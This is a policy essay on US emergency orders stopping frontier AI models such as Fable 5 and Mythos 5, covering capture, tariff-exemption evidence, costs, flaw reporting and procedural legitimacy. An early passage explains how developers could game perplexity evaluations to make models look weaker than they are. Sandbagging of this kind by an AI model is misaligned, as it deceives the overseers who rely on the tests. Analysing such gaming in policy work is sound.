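To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a text piece by piece and records the probability the model gave each piece before seeing it. For n pieces with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). If the model gave every correct piece a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely options each time. A lower number means better prediction. Since prediction tends to improve as developers train larger models on more data, perplexity is a rough measure of general ability that doesn't require anyone to choose a list of dangerous tasks.

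Even comparing two models' perplexity needs some care, because models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models each give a 1,000-character passage a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰. One divides the passage into 250 pieces and has a perplexity of 4. The other divides it into 200 and has a perplexity of about 5.7, although it predicted the passage equally well. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total of 500 bits by the number of characters, which gives both models half a bit per character.

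Gaming the measure is harder to prevent. Developers usually want high test scores, but under a limit they would want their models to look weak. A developer could submit a version that spreads its probabilities more evenly, which raises its perplexity even if it still ranks the right answer first. The developer could also stop improving the model's predictions and use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. A model can get much better at hacking this way without predicting ordinary text any better.

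Perplexity also doesn't measure safeguards outside the model, so a test of the model that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share would give them the same score. It might help officials decide which models are strong enough to need close attention, but they can't use it to determine whether a jailbreak has made one of those models more dangerous than another.

Officials can make a useful comparison without a universal standard. Before stopping a model, they could try the attack that worries them on its three or four closest competitors, using the same tools and time, and put the results in the file. If a difficult attack would take too long to test in an emergency, they could finish the comparison after the order. The attack in Amazon's report was not difficult, and Anthropic had compared its results with GPT-5.5 by the evening the letter arrived. The government's testers could probably have done the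 same that afternoon.

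## Whether discretion lets companies and officials bend the decision

Testers can compare a suspect model with its competitors in an afternoon, but only if an official asks them to. An official who wants to help one company or hurt another may prefer not to know the result. Unpublished standards make such bias easy to hide, because outsiders can't tell it from an unusual but fair decision.

Critics often call all such bias "capture", which mixes up three risks with different causes.

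- The industry captures its regulator. AI companies as a group might persuade officials to leave dangerous models online, or to write rules that only the largest companies can meet.
- A company uses the regulator against a rival, for example by reporting a competitor's flaw in the hope that officials will switch the competitor's model off.
- Politicians punish or reward a company for their own reasons, even if no other company has asked them to.

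The United States has shut down too few AI models for anyone to measure these risks directly. The best evidence comes from tariffs, where officials made thousands of similar decisions.

### Tariff exemptions and campaign donations

In 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods and let importers apply for exemptions for individual products. It said it would consider whether a tariff would seriously harm American interests, whether the product was available outside China, and whether the product was strategically important to China. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied 7,015 applications from publicly traded companies, of which officials approved 14.6%. It compared these decisions with each company's lobbying and with the donations of its political action committee, which pools money from employees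 and other associates. The figures came from the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs began, so companies could not have been donating to get an exemption.

Companies were more likely to win approval if their committees had given more to Republicans, who controlled the executive branch. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies typically differ) in these donations raised the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points, while the same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points. Each effect is about a quarter of the average approval rate. Lobbying raised the chance by 2.15 points, but this result was not statistically significant in several later checks.

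Companies don't donate at random, so these figures alone don't prove that donations caused the decisions. The researchers tested other explanations by leaving out Republican-leaning states, allowing for industry and number of employees, and examining products for which officials had approved one company and refused another. The donation results held each time. The penalty for supporting Democrats is the most telling result, because donors might do better simply by having more chances to explain their case, but that wouldn't explain why giving to the other party hurts a company's chances.

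Officials still mostly followed their stated criteria, and almost never exempted products on a list of China's strategic industries. The researchers estimate that political spending produced a net 94 of the roughly 1,020 approvals, after subtracting the exemptions that some companies lost because of their donations. The bias probably mattered most in close cases. An emergency order against an AI model is likely to be a close case, because the evidence will be incomplete and the two sides will disagree about what it means.

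In a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers stressed that their findings cover a single administration, President Trump's first. That makes the findings more relevant to June 2026 than to another president's decisions. But an exemption is a favour a company asks for, and officials may behave differently when deciding whether to shut a product down.

Fotak and colleagues also cite earlier studies of enforcement. Frank Yu and Xiaoyun Yu found in 2011 that regulators were 38% less likely to detect fraud at companies that lobbied, and that these companies' frauds went undetected for 117 days longer. Maria Correia reported in 2014 that politically connected companies were less likely to face enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission, and paid lower penalties when they faced it. Both results are consistent with political protection but don't prove it, because a company that knows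 it is committing fraud has an extra reason to lobby, and a well-connected company can usually afford better lawyers. Researchers also can't count the frauds that nobody discovered.

Nobody could do a similar study of AI shutdowns. To have a four in five chance of detecting a difference of 3.94 points, a researcher would need about 1,400 decisions for each of two groups of companies. If officials stop a few models a year, it would take centuries to detect a bias of that size from the outcomes, so anyone who wants to prove bias will need documents and testimony.

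### A more open process at the Commerce Department

The government also put tariffs on steel and aluminium in 2018, and left decisions on exemptions to BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau. BIS posted the applications online and let other companies object. Fotak and colleagues examined 14,671 applications and found that officials had approved almost 89% and that political spending made no measurable difference. They credit the greater openness and oversight, which is plausible, but the two programmes also differed in agency, products and approval rates, so the comparison can't show that openness was the cause.

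*Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019), a report by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, describes more than 100 meetings and phone calls between officials and interested companies. Investigators found no official record of what was discussed in any of them. In one case, a company that objected to other companies' exemptions contacted BIS about a criterion for screening applications, and BIS changed it within days. The investigators found no sign that applicants knew about the exchange or had a chance to respond. The investigators expected the change to make BIS reject more applications before posting them. A full audit published by the same office in 2021 also found that officials had denied exemptions based on incomplete and contradictory information.

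The inspector general reported only an appearance of improper influence, and had no evidence that BIS reversed any of the approvals it reconsidered for an objector. But the findings show that a study of donations can miss private access to officials. Objectors, often American metal producers who benefit when tariffs make imports expensive, had that access whichever party they supported. The same bureau issues is-informed letters, which involve no public application or open period for objections.

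### Capture and the use of regulators against rivals

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that officials design and run the rules "primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article became the standard reference for "regulatory capture", though Stigler never used the phrase in it. Stigler thought companies would rather have the government keep out new competitors than pay subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. He pointed out that the agency regulating American airlines had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

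Stigler's best example is about weight limits on trucks, which were the railways' rivals. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could therefore compete with the trains. The number of stations a truck serves doesn't change how much its weight damages the road. Across the country, Stigler found stricter weight limits in states where railways carried freight over short distances and trucks threatened them most. But he also found looser limits in states with better roads, so the public's interest in its highways seems to have mattered too.

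*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a company might prefer to raise a competitor's costs than to cut its own prices. A company that tries to ruin a competitor by cutting prices loses money on every sale. If it raises the competitor's costs instead, it may lose nothing, and it can profit immediately if the competitor has to produce less and charge more. An AI company could do this at very little expense by tipping off the government about a jailbreak in a competitor's model. Its engineers might spend a few days finding the jailbreak, and the competitor might lose its best product for weeks.

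Stories like this are easy to tell about almost any regulation. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars have often inferred capture just from seeing who gained. They ask anyone alleging capture to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intentionally acted to bring this about, not just that it had a motive.

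Carpenter and Moss admit that this standard will miss some real capture, since companies rarely write down that they are working against the public. The standard suits scholars better than legislators, who can reasonably guard against a risk before anyone has proved a case. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where companies reduce its benefits but don't eliminate them. Proof that companies had influenced a power to stop AI models would therefore not be enough reason to abolish it.

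### Research on capture in AI policy

In early 2024, more than two years before the June order, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts came mostly from think tanks, universities and government, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Agenda-setting was the channel of influence they mentioned most, in 15 interviews, followed by advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10. Most worried that companies would get weak regulation or none. Most also thought companies had not yet captured American AI policy.

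That study is now mainly useful as history. The experts were discussing legislation, where companies often share an interest in lighter rules. An emergency order against one developer divides the industry, because competitors may gain customers while that developer's model is offline.

The more recent *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, sorts the tactics into 27 mechanisms and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The instances include companies' violations and disputed readings of copyright, privacy and labour law, which Carpenter and Moss would not count as capture unless the companies had also shifted policy. The researchers say they are not estimating the extent of capture, and the paper does not measure how often it succeeds.

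Scholars also disagree about who would capture the regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators depend on those companies for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues instead that industries threatened by AI, such as law, education, healthcare and the media, could lobby a central regulator to hold it back. The two concerns are compatible, since AI companies and the threatened industries would both benefit from influencing a regulator that can switch off a model within hours.

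### Suspicion and evidence in the June order

Amazon, which reportedly raised the alarm in June, invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells competing AI models. It stood to lose money as an investor and supplier if Fable 5 went offline, but it might have gained as a competitor, so its interests are very weak evidence of why it raised the alarm. Its chief executive reportedly warned about every company's frontier models, which doesn't look like an attempt to single out Anthropic.

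Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, the public evidence shows that Amazon acted, but not that it wanted a shutdown or that the order was against the public interest, which depends on how dangerous the flaw was. Amazon may have reported a problem that any responsible company would report. The five or more other companies that reportedly contacted officials are a better reason for concern, because nobody has said who they were or what they asked for. Some may have had only a competitor's interest.

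A company that honestly reports a competitor's flaws can still distort the government's decision. Officials can verify a reported jailbreak by trying it, without trusting the company that found it, but they don't see flaws that nobody looked for. If five companies test a competitor's new model and none of them publishes an attack on its own model, officials will receive five warnings about one model even if all six companies' models are equally vulnerable. Officials will believe they are following the evidence, and they will keep issuing orders against the newest or most successful model.

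The argument that the June letter was retaliation starts with the administration's existing dispute with Anthropic, in which a federal judge later found that the Pentagon had punished the company for its speech. Transformer wrote in June that this history made it hard to tell a safety measure from "an attempt to crush a company it dislikes". The Center for American Progress thinks the administration has given people little reason to trust its motives. Suspicion is reasonable, but the Commerce Department sent the letter, and the Pentagon's motives in March don't prove that Lutnick shared them. Two weeks after the letter, officials also asked OpenAI, with which they had no comparable feud, to hold back a model.

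A grudge might have affected how officials acted, even if it didn't affect whether they acted. Officials made a request to OpenAI and held a month of discussions with the company, but they gave Anthropic a deadline and threatened criminal penalties. Anthropic had already released its model, which explains part of the difference without any grudge. The table lists evidence that could support each suspicion.

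| Risk | Reason for suspicion | Innocent explanation | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture by the industry | Large AI companies are drafting the scale for judging jailbreaks | They know the most about jailbreaks | Messages in which they choose a threshold because their own models pass it |
| Use against a rival | Several companies contacted officials just before the order | Companies should report dangers they find | A request for a shutdown from a company that knew its own model had the same flaw |
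| Punishment by officials | The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic | Officials had received a new report of a flaw | A message giving the dispute as a reason to act, or a demand unrelated to security as the price of lifting the order |

Some of this evidence probably doesn't exist, and the rest would be in phone records, emails and drafts that only a court, Congress or an inspector general could obtain. The lack of published proof is therefore weak evidence that nothing improper happened.

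### Procedure that favours companies with lawyers

Companies can also capture the hearings and written records that might be used to limit discretion. The law professor Wendy Wagner calls one version of this "information capture". *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument that companies with large budgets gain an advantage over everyone else by submitting huge amounts of technical material. Officials have to read it all, and groups with two staff members can't answer it.

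The steel tariffs offer some support. Companies filed about 106,000 requests for exemptions, and officials rejected about 19,000 of them as incomplete or mistaken. A large importer can pay someone to fill in the forms correctly. The objector that persuaded BIS to change its screening criterion had also found a way to make the paperwork harder for others. Procedure costs money even when nobody abuses it. Stigler cited an estimate that federal reviews and their delays raised the price of natural gas sold across state lines by 5 to 6%.

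Tran and colleagues tested part of Wagner's idea on 2,664 public comments about federal AI policy. If companies were overwhelming officials with research, their comments should have cited the most sources. But universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as companies did in comments of the same length. The researchers found little support for the view that public comments alone allow information capture.

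This result is less reassuring than it sounds. Wagner worries about volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes much of the difference in volume. The researchers also left out reports attached to the comments. They counted what people cited, which doesn't show whom officials believed. And companies can make their case in private meetings, as they did in June, when there was no public docket.

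Wagner's argument justifies keeping emergency procedure short better than it justifies having none. A start-up without lawyers is at a disadvantage in a hearing, but it is at a much greater disadvantage if the outcome depends on whether its chief executive can reach a cabinet secretary by phone. Officials could limit each side to five pages and a test that the other side can repeat, which would take a small developer's engineers a day or two. They could also present their own evidence first, so that the company doesn't have to pay experts to guess what the problem is.

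### Matching the remedies to the risks

Disclosing contacts works best against pressure from rivals. The inspector general proposed that BIS document every discussion with an interested company and move emails about particular cases to official addresses. For an AI order, officials could log who called, what they asked for, and whether they compete with the developer or own part of it. Some informants need confidentiality, especially employees reporting their own company. Officials could keep informants' names from the public and still give the full log to the inspector general and any judge who hears the case.

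Publicity does less against political favouritism. Fotak and colleagues found that a company's share price rose about 2% over five days when officials approved its application despite donations and other factors that had made approval look unlikely. Prices hardly moved when a company with the right connections won approval. Investors had apparently recognised the favouritism and could trade on it, but it continued because they had no power to overturn a decision.

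Recusal removes from the decision any official who owns shares in a competitor or is in a personal dispute with the developer. It would have helped at the Pentagon, where the official who assessed Anthropic as a security risk was also negotiating its contract. For recusal to work in an emergency, the department would have to name a substitute in advance. But recusal can't do much if the president has the conflict. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who blocks one company's model and allows one from a competitor in which his family has invested. Any substitute would still answer to him, so only a court, Congress or an agency he couldn't easily control would be a real check.

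An independent technical assessor could correct for officials' reliance on whichever tips reach them by running every reported attack on competing models too, whether or not anyone had complained about those models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the skills, but Lutnick could overrule it or keep its findings private. It may also come to depend on the companies it tests, since Anthropic promised the government computing power for testing as part of the June settlement. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and independent funding for AI research, which would reduce that dependence. Even a fully independent assessor could establish only what a model does. Someone else would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and politics could influence that decision.

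Published reasons make a decision easier to check, though agencies can write them mainly to survive a lawsuit. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. A careful explanation is therefore weak evidence that officials had an open mind. Published reasons are more useful in later cases. If officials write that they stopped one model because a bypass produced working attack code, its developer can try the same bypass on a favoured competitor's model and, if it works there too, ask why that model is still online.

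## What sudden orders cost in predictability and legitimacy

A developer that can't tell why officials left a competitor's model online can't predict whether they will shut down its own next. Its customers and investors face the same uncertainty, which harms them even in years when officials shut down no models. Supporters of quick action can reasonably ask whether this harm is large enough to matter.

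### Customers who depend on one model

The June shutdown was an annoyance for many users. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that its reviewer's software project was "stopped in its tracks" because Anthropic's older models were much less accurate at it. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the order, claimed far worse harm.

Law firms soon told clients to prepare for a repeat. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool that could call the two models, identify which foreign employees could reach them, and record when access stopped and what replaced it. The firm also warned that a customer's contracts, data rules or validation procedures might require a review before it switched models. A company with a good substitute ready may therefore be unable to use it immediately.

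Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch* recommended never building around a single model. It described another government order as a matter of "when, not if", and also gave the commercial reasons that developers retire models and raise prices. Only part of the cost of keeping a backup model is therefore due to the government.

That part could still be large. Suppose a backup costs a business $20,000 a year to maintain, and an 18-day outage without one would cost it $90,000. The backup is worth paying for if the chance of such an outage in a given year is above 22%. If 10,000 businesses pay for one, they spend $200 million a year in total, even if no order ever comes. Customers of models well below a published threshold could save that money.

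Chamberlain Hrdlicka also noted a harm to privacy, since a developer that knows its users' nationality can keep serving the Americans among them. Any developer that fears a similar order now has a reason to ask every customer for a passport.

### Investment

In *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles* (2012), Brandon Julio and Youngsuk Yook measured how companies invest when they can't foresee government policy. They studied companies in 48 countries around national elections between 1980 and 2005. Companies invested 4.8% less on average in election years than in other years, after allowing for economic conditions and growth opportunities. Many countries fix their election dates well in advance, so a slump is unlikely to have caused both the election and the fall in investment. The usual explanation is that companies delay investments they can't easily reverse, such as new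 factories, until they know who has won.

Investment in a data centre is also hard to reverse, so some of this should apply to AI. But an AI developer is probably less willing to wait, because it may lose its place among the leaders, while a company that waits for an election loses a few months. On the other hand, uncertainty about an unpublished standard can last for years, whereas an election ends on a known date. The 4.8% is therefore good evidence that unpredictable policy discourages investment, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in AI.

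Anthropic's case suggests that the effect on a leading developer was small. The company had already filed confidentially to go public when Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, described the risk that the government could shut it down. In its prospectus, Anthropic later told investors about the June order and warned that similar actions could follow, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also said that it might face enforcement that similar rivals would not, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Companies routinely include warnings about policy, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) pointed out, but few have recently had their best product shut down.

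The threat of another order didn't deter investors from buying Anthropic shares. The company raised $81.3 billion in November, the most any company has raised in a first share sale, and the shares opened 34% above the offer price, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Investors might have paid even more without that threat.

The order may have affected Anthropic's worst-case value more than its typical one. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared forecasts from before and after the order. The central estimate of the company's value hardly moved, but the pessimistic one fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the Commerce Department lifted the controls. These are one forecaster's guesses, but the pattern is plausible for a company with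 several products. A start-up with only one model could lose all its revenue for 18 days under a similar order, so its investors would have more reason to worry about the worst case.

### Willingness to report flaws

Officials depend on companies to tell them about dangers. They became more interested in restricting AI in the spring, after companies with early access to Mythos warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, *The Next Mythos Moments*, 2026). Anthropic had chosen to give those companies access. In June, Amazon's report led to the shutdown. A developer could conclude that it is more likely to lose a model if more outsiders examine it.

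Suppose one report of a flaw in 50 leads to a shutdown that costs the developer $180 million. Each report then has an expected cost of $3.6 million, on top of the cost of fixing the flaw. The developer can reduce this expected cost by fixing more flaws before launch, which is what officials want. It can also give outside testers less access, forbid them by contract to contact the government, or tell its own engineers not to write down bad results.

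Testers also have reasons not to report what they find. A network defender who reports a jailbreak may lose a tool she uses every day, and a researcher who depends on a developer for access may prefer to tell only the developer. Competitors may still gain from a shutdown, so officials might get fewer reports from people who rely on a developer and more from its rivals. Even rivals would be careful about reporting a technique that works on several models, since the report could be used as evidence against their own.

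On 30 June, the day it got its models back, Anthropic promised to report more. It announced a programme through which security researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5, and a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to notify officials of "significant" jailbreaks, give them its threat intelligence reports before publishing them, and join a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. These promises are some evidence against a chilling effect on reporting, but Anthropic was under unusual pressure when it made them, and the word "significant" leaves it some discretion over which jailbreaks to report. Without a count of reports before and after June, the chilling effect remains a prediction.

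Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others in American aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, though crimes and accidents are excluded. In an AI version, officials could promise not to stop a model solely because its developer reported a flaw and fixed it within, say, three days. The promise would need an exception for flaws that attackers are already using. Developers would still be tempted to hide the worst flaws, so the law would also need penalties for concealment.

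### Reactions abroad

Foreign politicians responded to the order within days. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reported that the British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Australia.

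The French AI and Digital Council, in *Dependence Day?* (2026), called the order a step towards the "practical normalisation" of cutting off foreign users. The council also thought the American approach now closely resembled China's, in which the state asserts control over technology. Game developers worried about depending on foreign cloud services, game engines and advertising networks, and their European federation, EGDF (2026), called the shutdown "another major alarm bell".

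These statements show that the order alarmed people, but not that it changed what they will buy. Many European politicians already wanted a domestic AI industry. Nine days before the order, the European Commission had published a plan for chips, cloud computing and AI, with an estimated €422 billion of investment over a decade. Nolan reports that under that plan only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty requirement. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, questioned whether Europe should pay to match American models if the gap in ability is only a few percentage points.

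A fairer procedure would have prevented only some of the alarm, because a British hospital would lose its model even if Anthropic got a hearing in Washington. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that the United States may have had legitimate security grounds, but that the way it acted could encourage allies to depend on it less. According to Hendrix's *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, part of the worry was that Washington would revoke access case by case. Officials could have eased that worry by publishing their criteria, and could have spared close allies most of the harm by exempting them. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) expected Chinese developers to benefit from American limits on release and export, which would harm American security as well as business.

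### Whether fair procedure makes people accept a decision

The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people accept decisions against them more readily if the process seems fair. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Those who had dealt with the police or courts cared a lot about whether officials had listened to them and treated them fairly, even when the result went against them. People who saw the authorities as legitimate were also more likely to obey the law. *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution* (Lind et al., 1993) also found that parties in court-ordered arbitration were more likely to accept an award if they thought the procedure had been fair.

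*Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* (Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues, 2013) pooled evaluations of police programmes. Fairer treatment raised by about 60% the odds that people would comply or cooperate. If half would have cooperated without it, about 62% would with it. The programmes also made people more satisfied, but their effect on whether people thought the police were legitimate was not statistically significant.

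Later work gives reasons for caution. Surveys can't easily separate cause from effect, because people who already trust the police may rate the same treatment as fairer than others would. In a randomised trial of Scottish traffic stops, Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford (2015) found that a script designed to make officers seem fairer did not increase drivers' trust in the police and left them less satisfied. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, 2019) reports a series of experiments on public decisions in which people's acceptance depended far more on whether they liked the outcome than on the procedure.

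That last result is the most relevant to an AI shutdown, because almost everyone affected is a customer who takes no part in the procedure. A hearing would probably do little to console these customers, but it matters more to developers, who would take part and whose help officials need to fix the flaw.

Written reasons can reach a larger audience, and even people who hate the outcome can check them. *Leviathan Waking*, in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, complained in June that there was "no actual policy to criticize", only two sides contradicting each other. AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* argues that a government will struggle to keep the trust of the public and industry if it can't explain why it restricts one model while similar capabilities remain available elsewhere.

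### What the public wants

Polls from autumn 2026 suggest that American voters would tolerate a good deal of government action.

- In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters thought that the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).
- An AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, as reported by Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The vast majority wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, according to Ortutay and Sanders, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.
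- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 76% put safety first and 12% innovation. Only 19% approved of President Trump's handling of AI policy, and 52% disapproved.

These results don't show whether people want officials to be able to stop a particular model without a hearing. Someone can want much more safety and still distrust the officials who would provide it. The last poll suggests that many voters do, since even among Republicans only 40% approved of the president's AI policy.

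### The cost of doing nothing, and the value of surprise

The danger of delay justifies acting quickly, but not keeping the criteria secret. Supporters of quick action reasonably argue that if officials waited for a hearing and a model then helped someone attack a hospital, the public would lose far more trust in them than it lost over an 18-day mistake. This is more plausible because the polls show that so many people already think their leaders are too relaxed about AI.

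One defence of secrecy is that some unpredictability may deter recklessness, because a developer that doesn't know exactly where the limit is may stay well short of it instead of building right up to it. John Calfee and Richard Craswell (1984), in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*, showed that uncertainty can make people more careful than the law requires, but can also make them less careful.

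Whether the threat of a shutdown makes a developer more careful depends on how much being careful lowers the risk. Suppose extra safeguards cost $20 million and a shutdown costs $180 million. If the safeguards cut the chance of a shutdown from 30% to 10%, they save $36 million on average and are worth buying. If shutdowns depend mostly on politics or on who calls a cabinet secretary, the same safeguards might cut the chance only from 30% to 25%. They would then save $9 million on average, which is less than they cost.

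Other developers could draw that second lesson from June. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch and gave the model its strongest protections yet. It still lost the model three days after release. Officials would answer that the model was also unusually capable, but they had published nothing on how much protection would be enough.

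Tax authorities publish the rules but keep secret whom they will audit, so they get the benefit of surprise without making the rules unpredictable. AI officials could likewise publish what counts as a serious failure and test models for it without warning.

### What a published standard would change

| Cost | What a published standard would remove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Backup models | The worry for customers of models well below the line | Customers of the strongest models could still lose them overnight |
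| Lost investment | Much of the guesswork about which products are at risk | Officials could move the line |
| Unreported flaws | The fear of reporting minor ones | A reason to hide the most serious ones |
| Distrust abroad | Doubt about what might lead to a cut-off | Washington's power to cut allies off |
| Suspicion of bias | Some of it, since outsiders could compare an order with the rule | Officials' judgement in borderline cases |

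Officials can write and publish such a standard long before an emergency, so they can avoid the harms in the middle column without delaying an order. The harms in the right column come with any power to stop a model quickly, even if that power is well designed. An occasional order that prevents a catastrophe could easily justify them, but frequent orders over ordinary jailbreaks probably would not.
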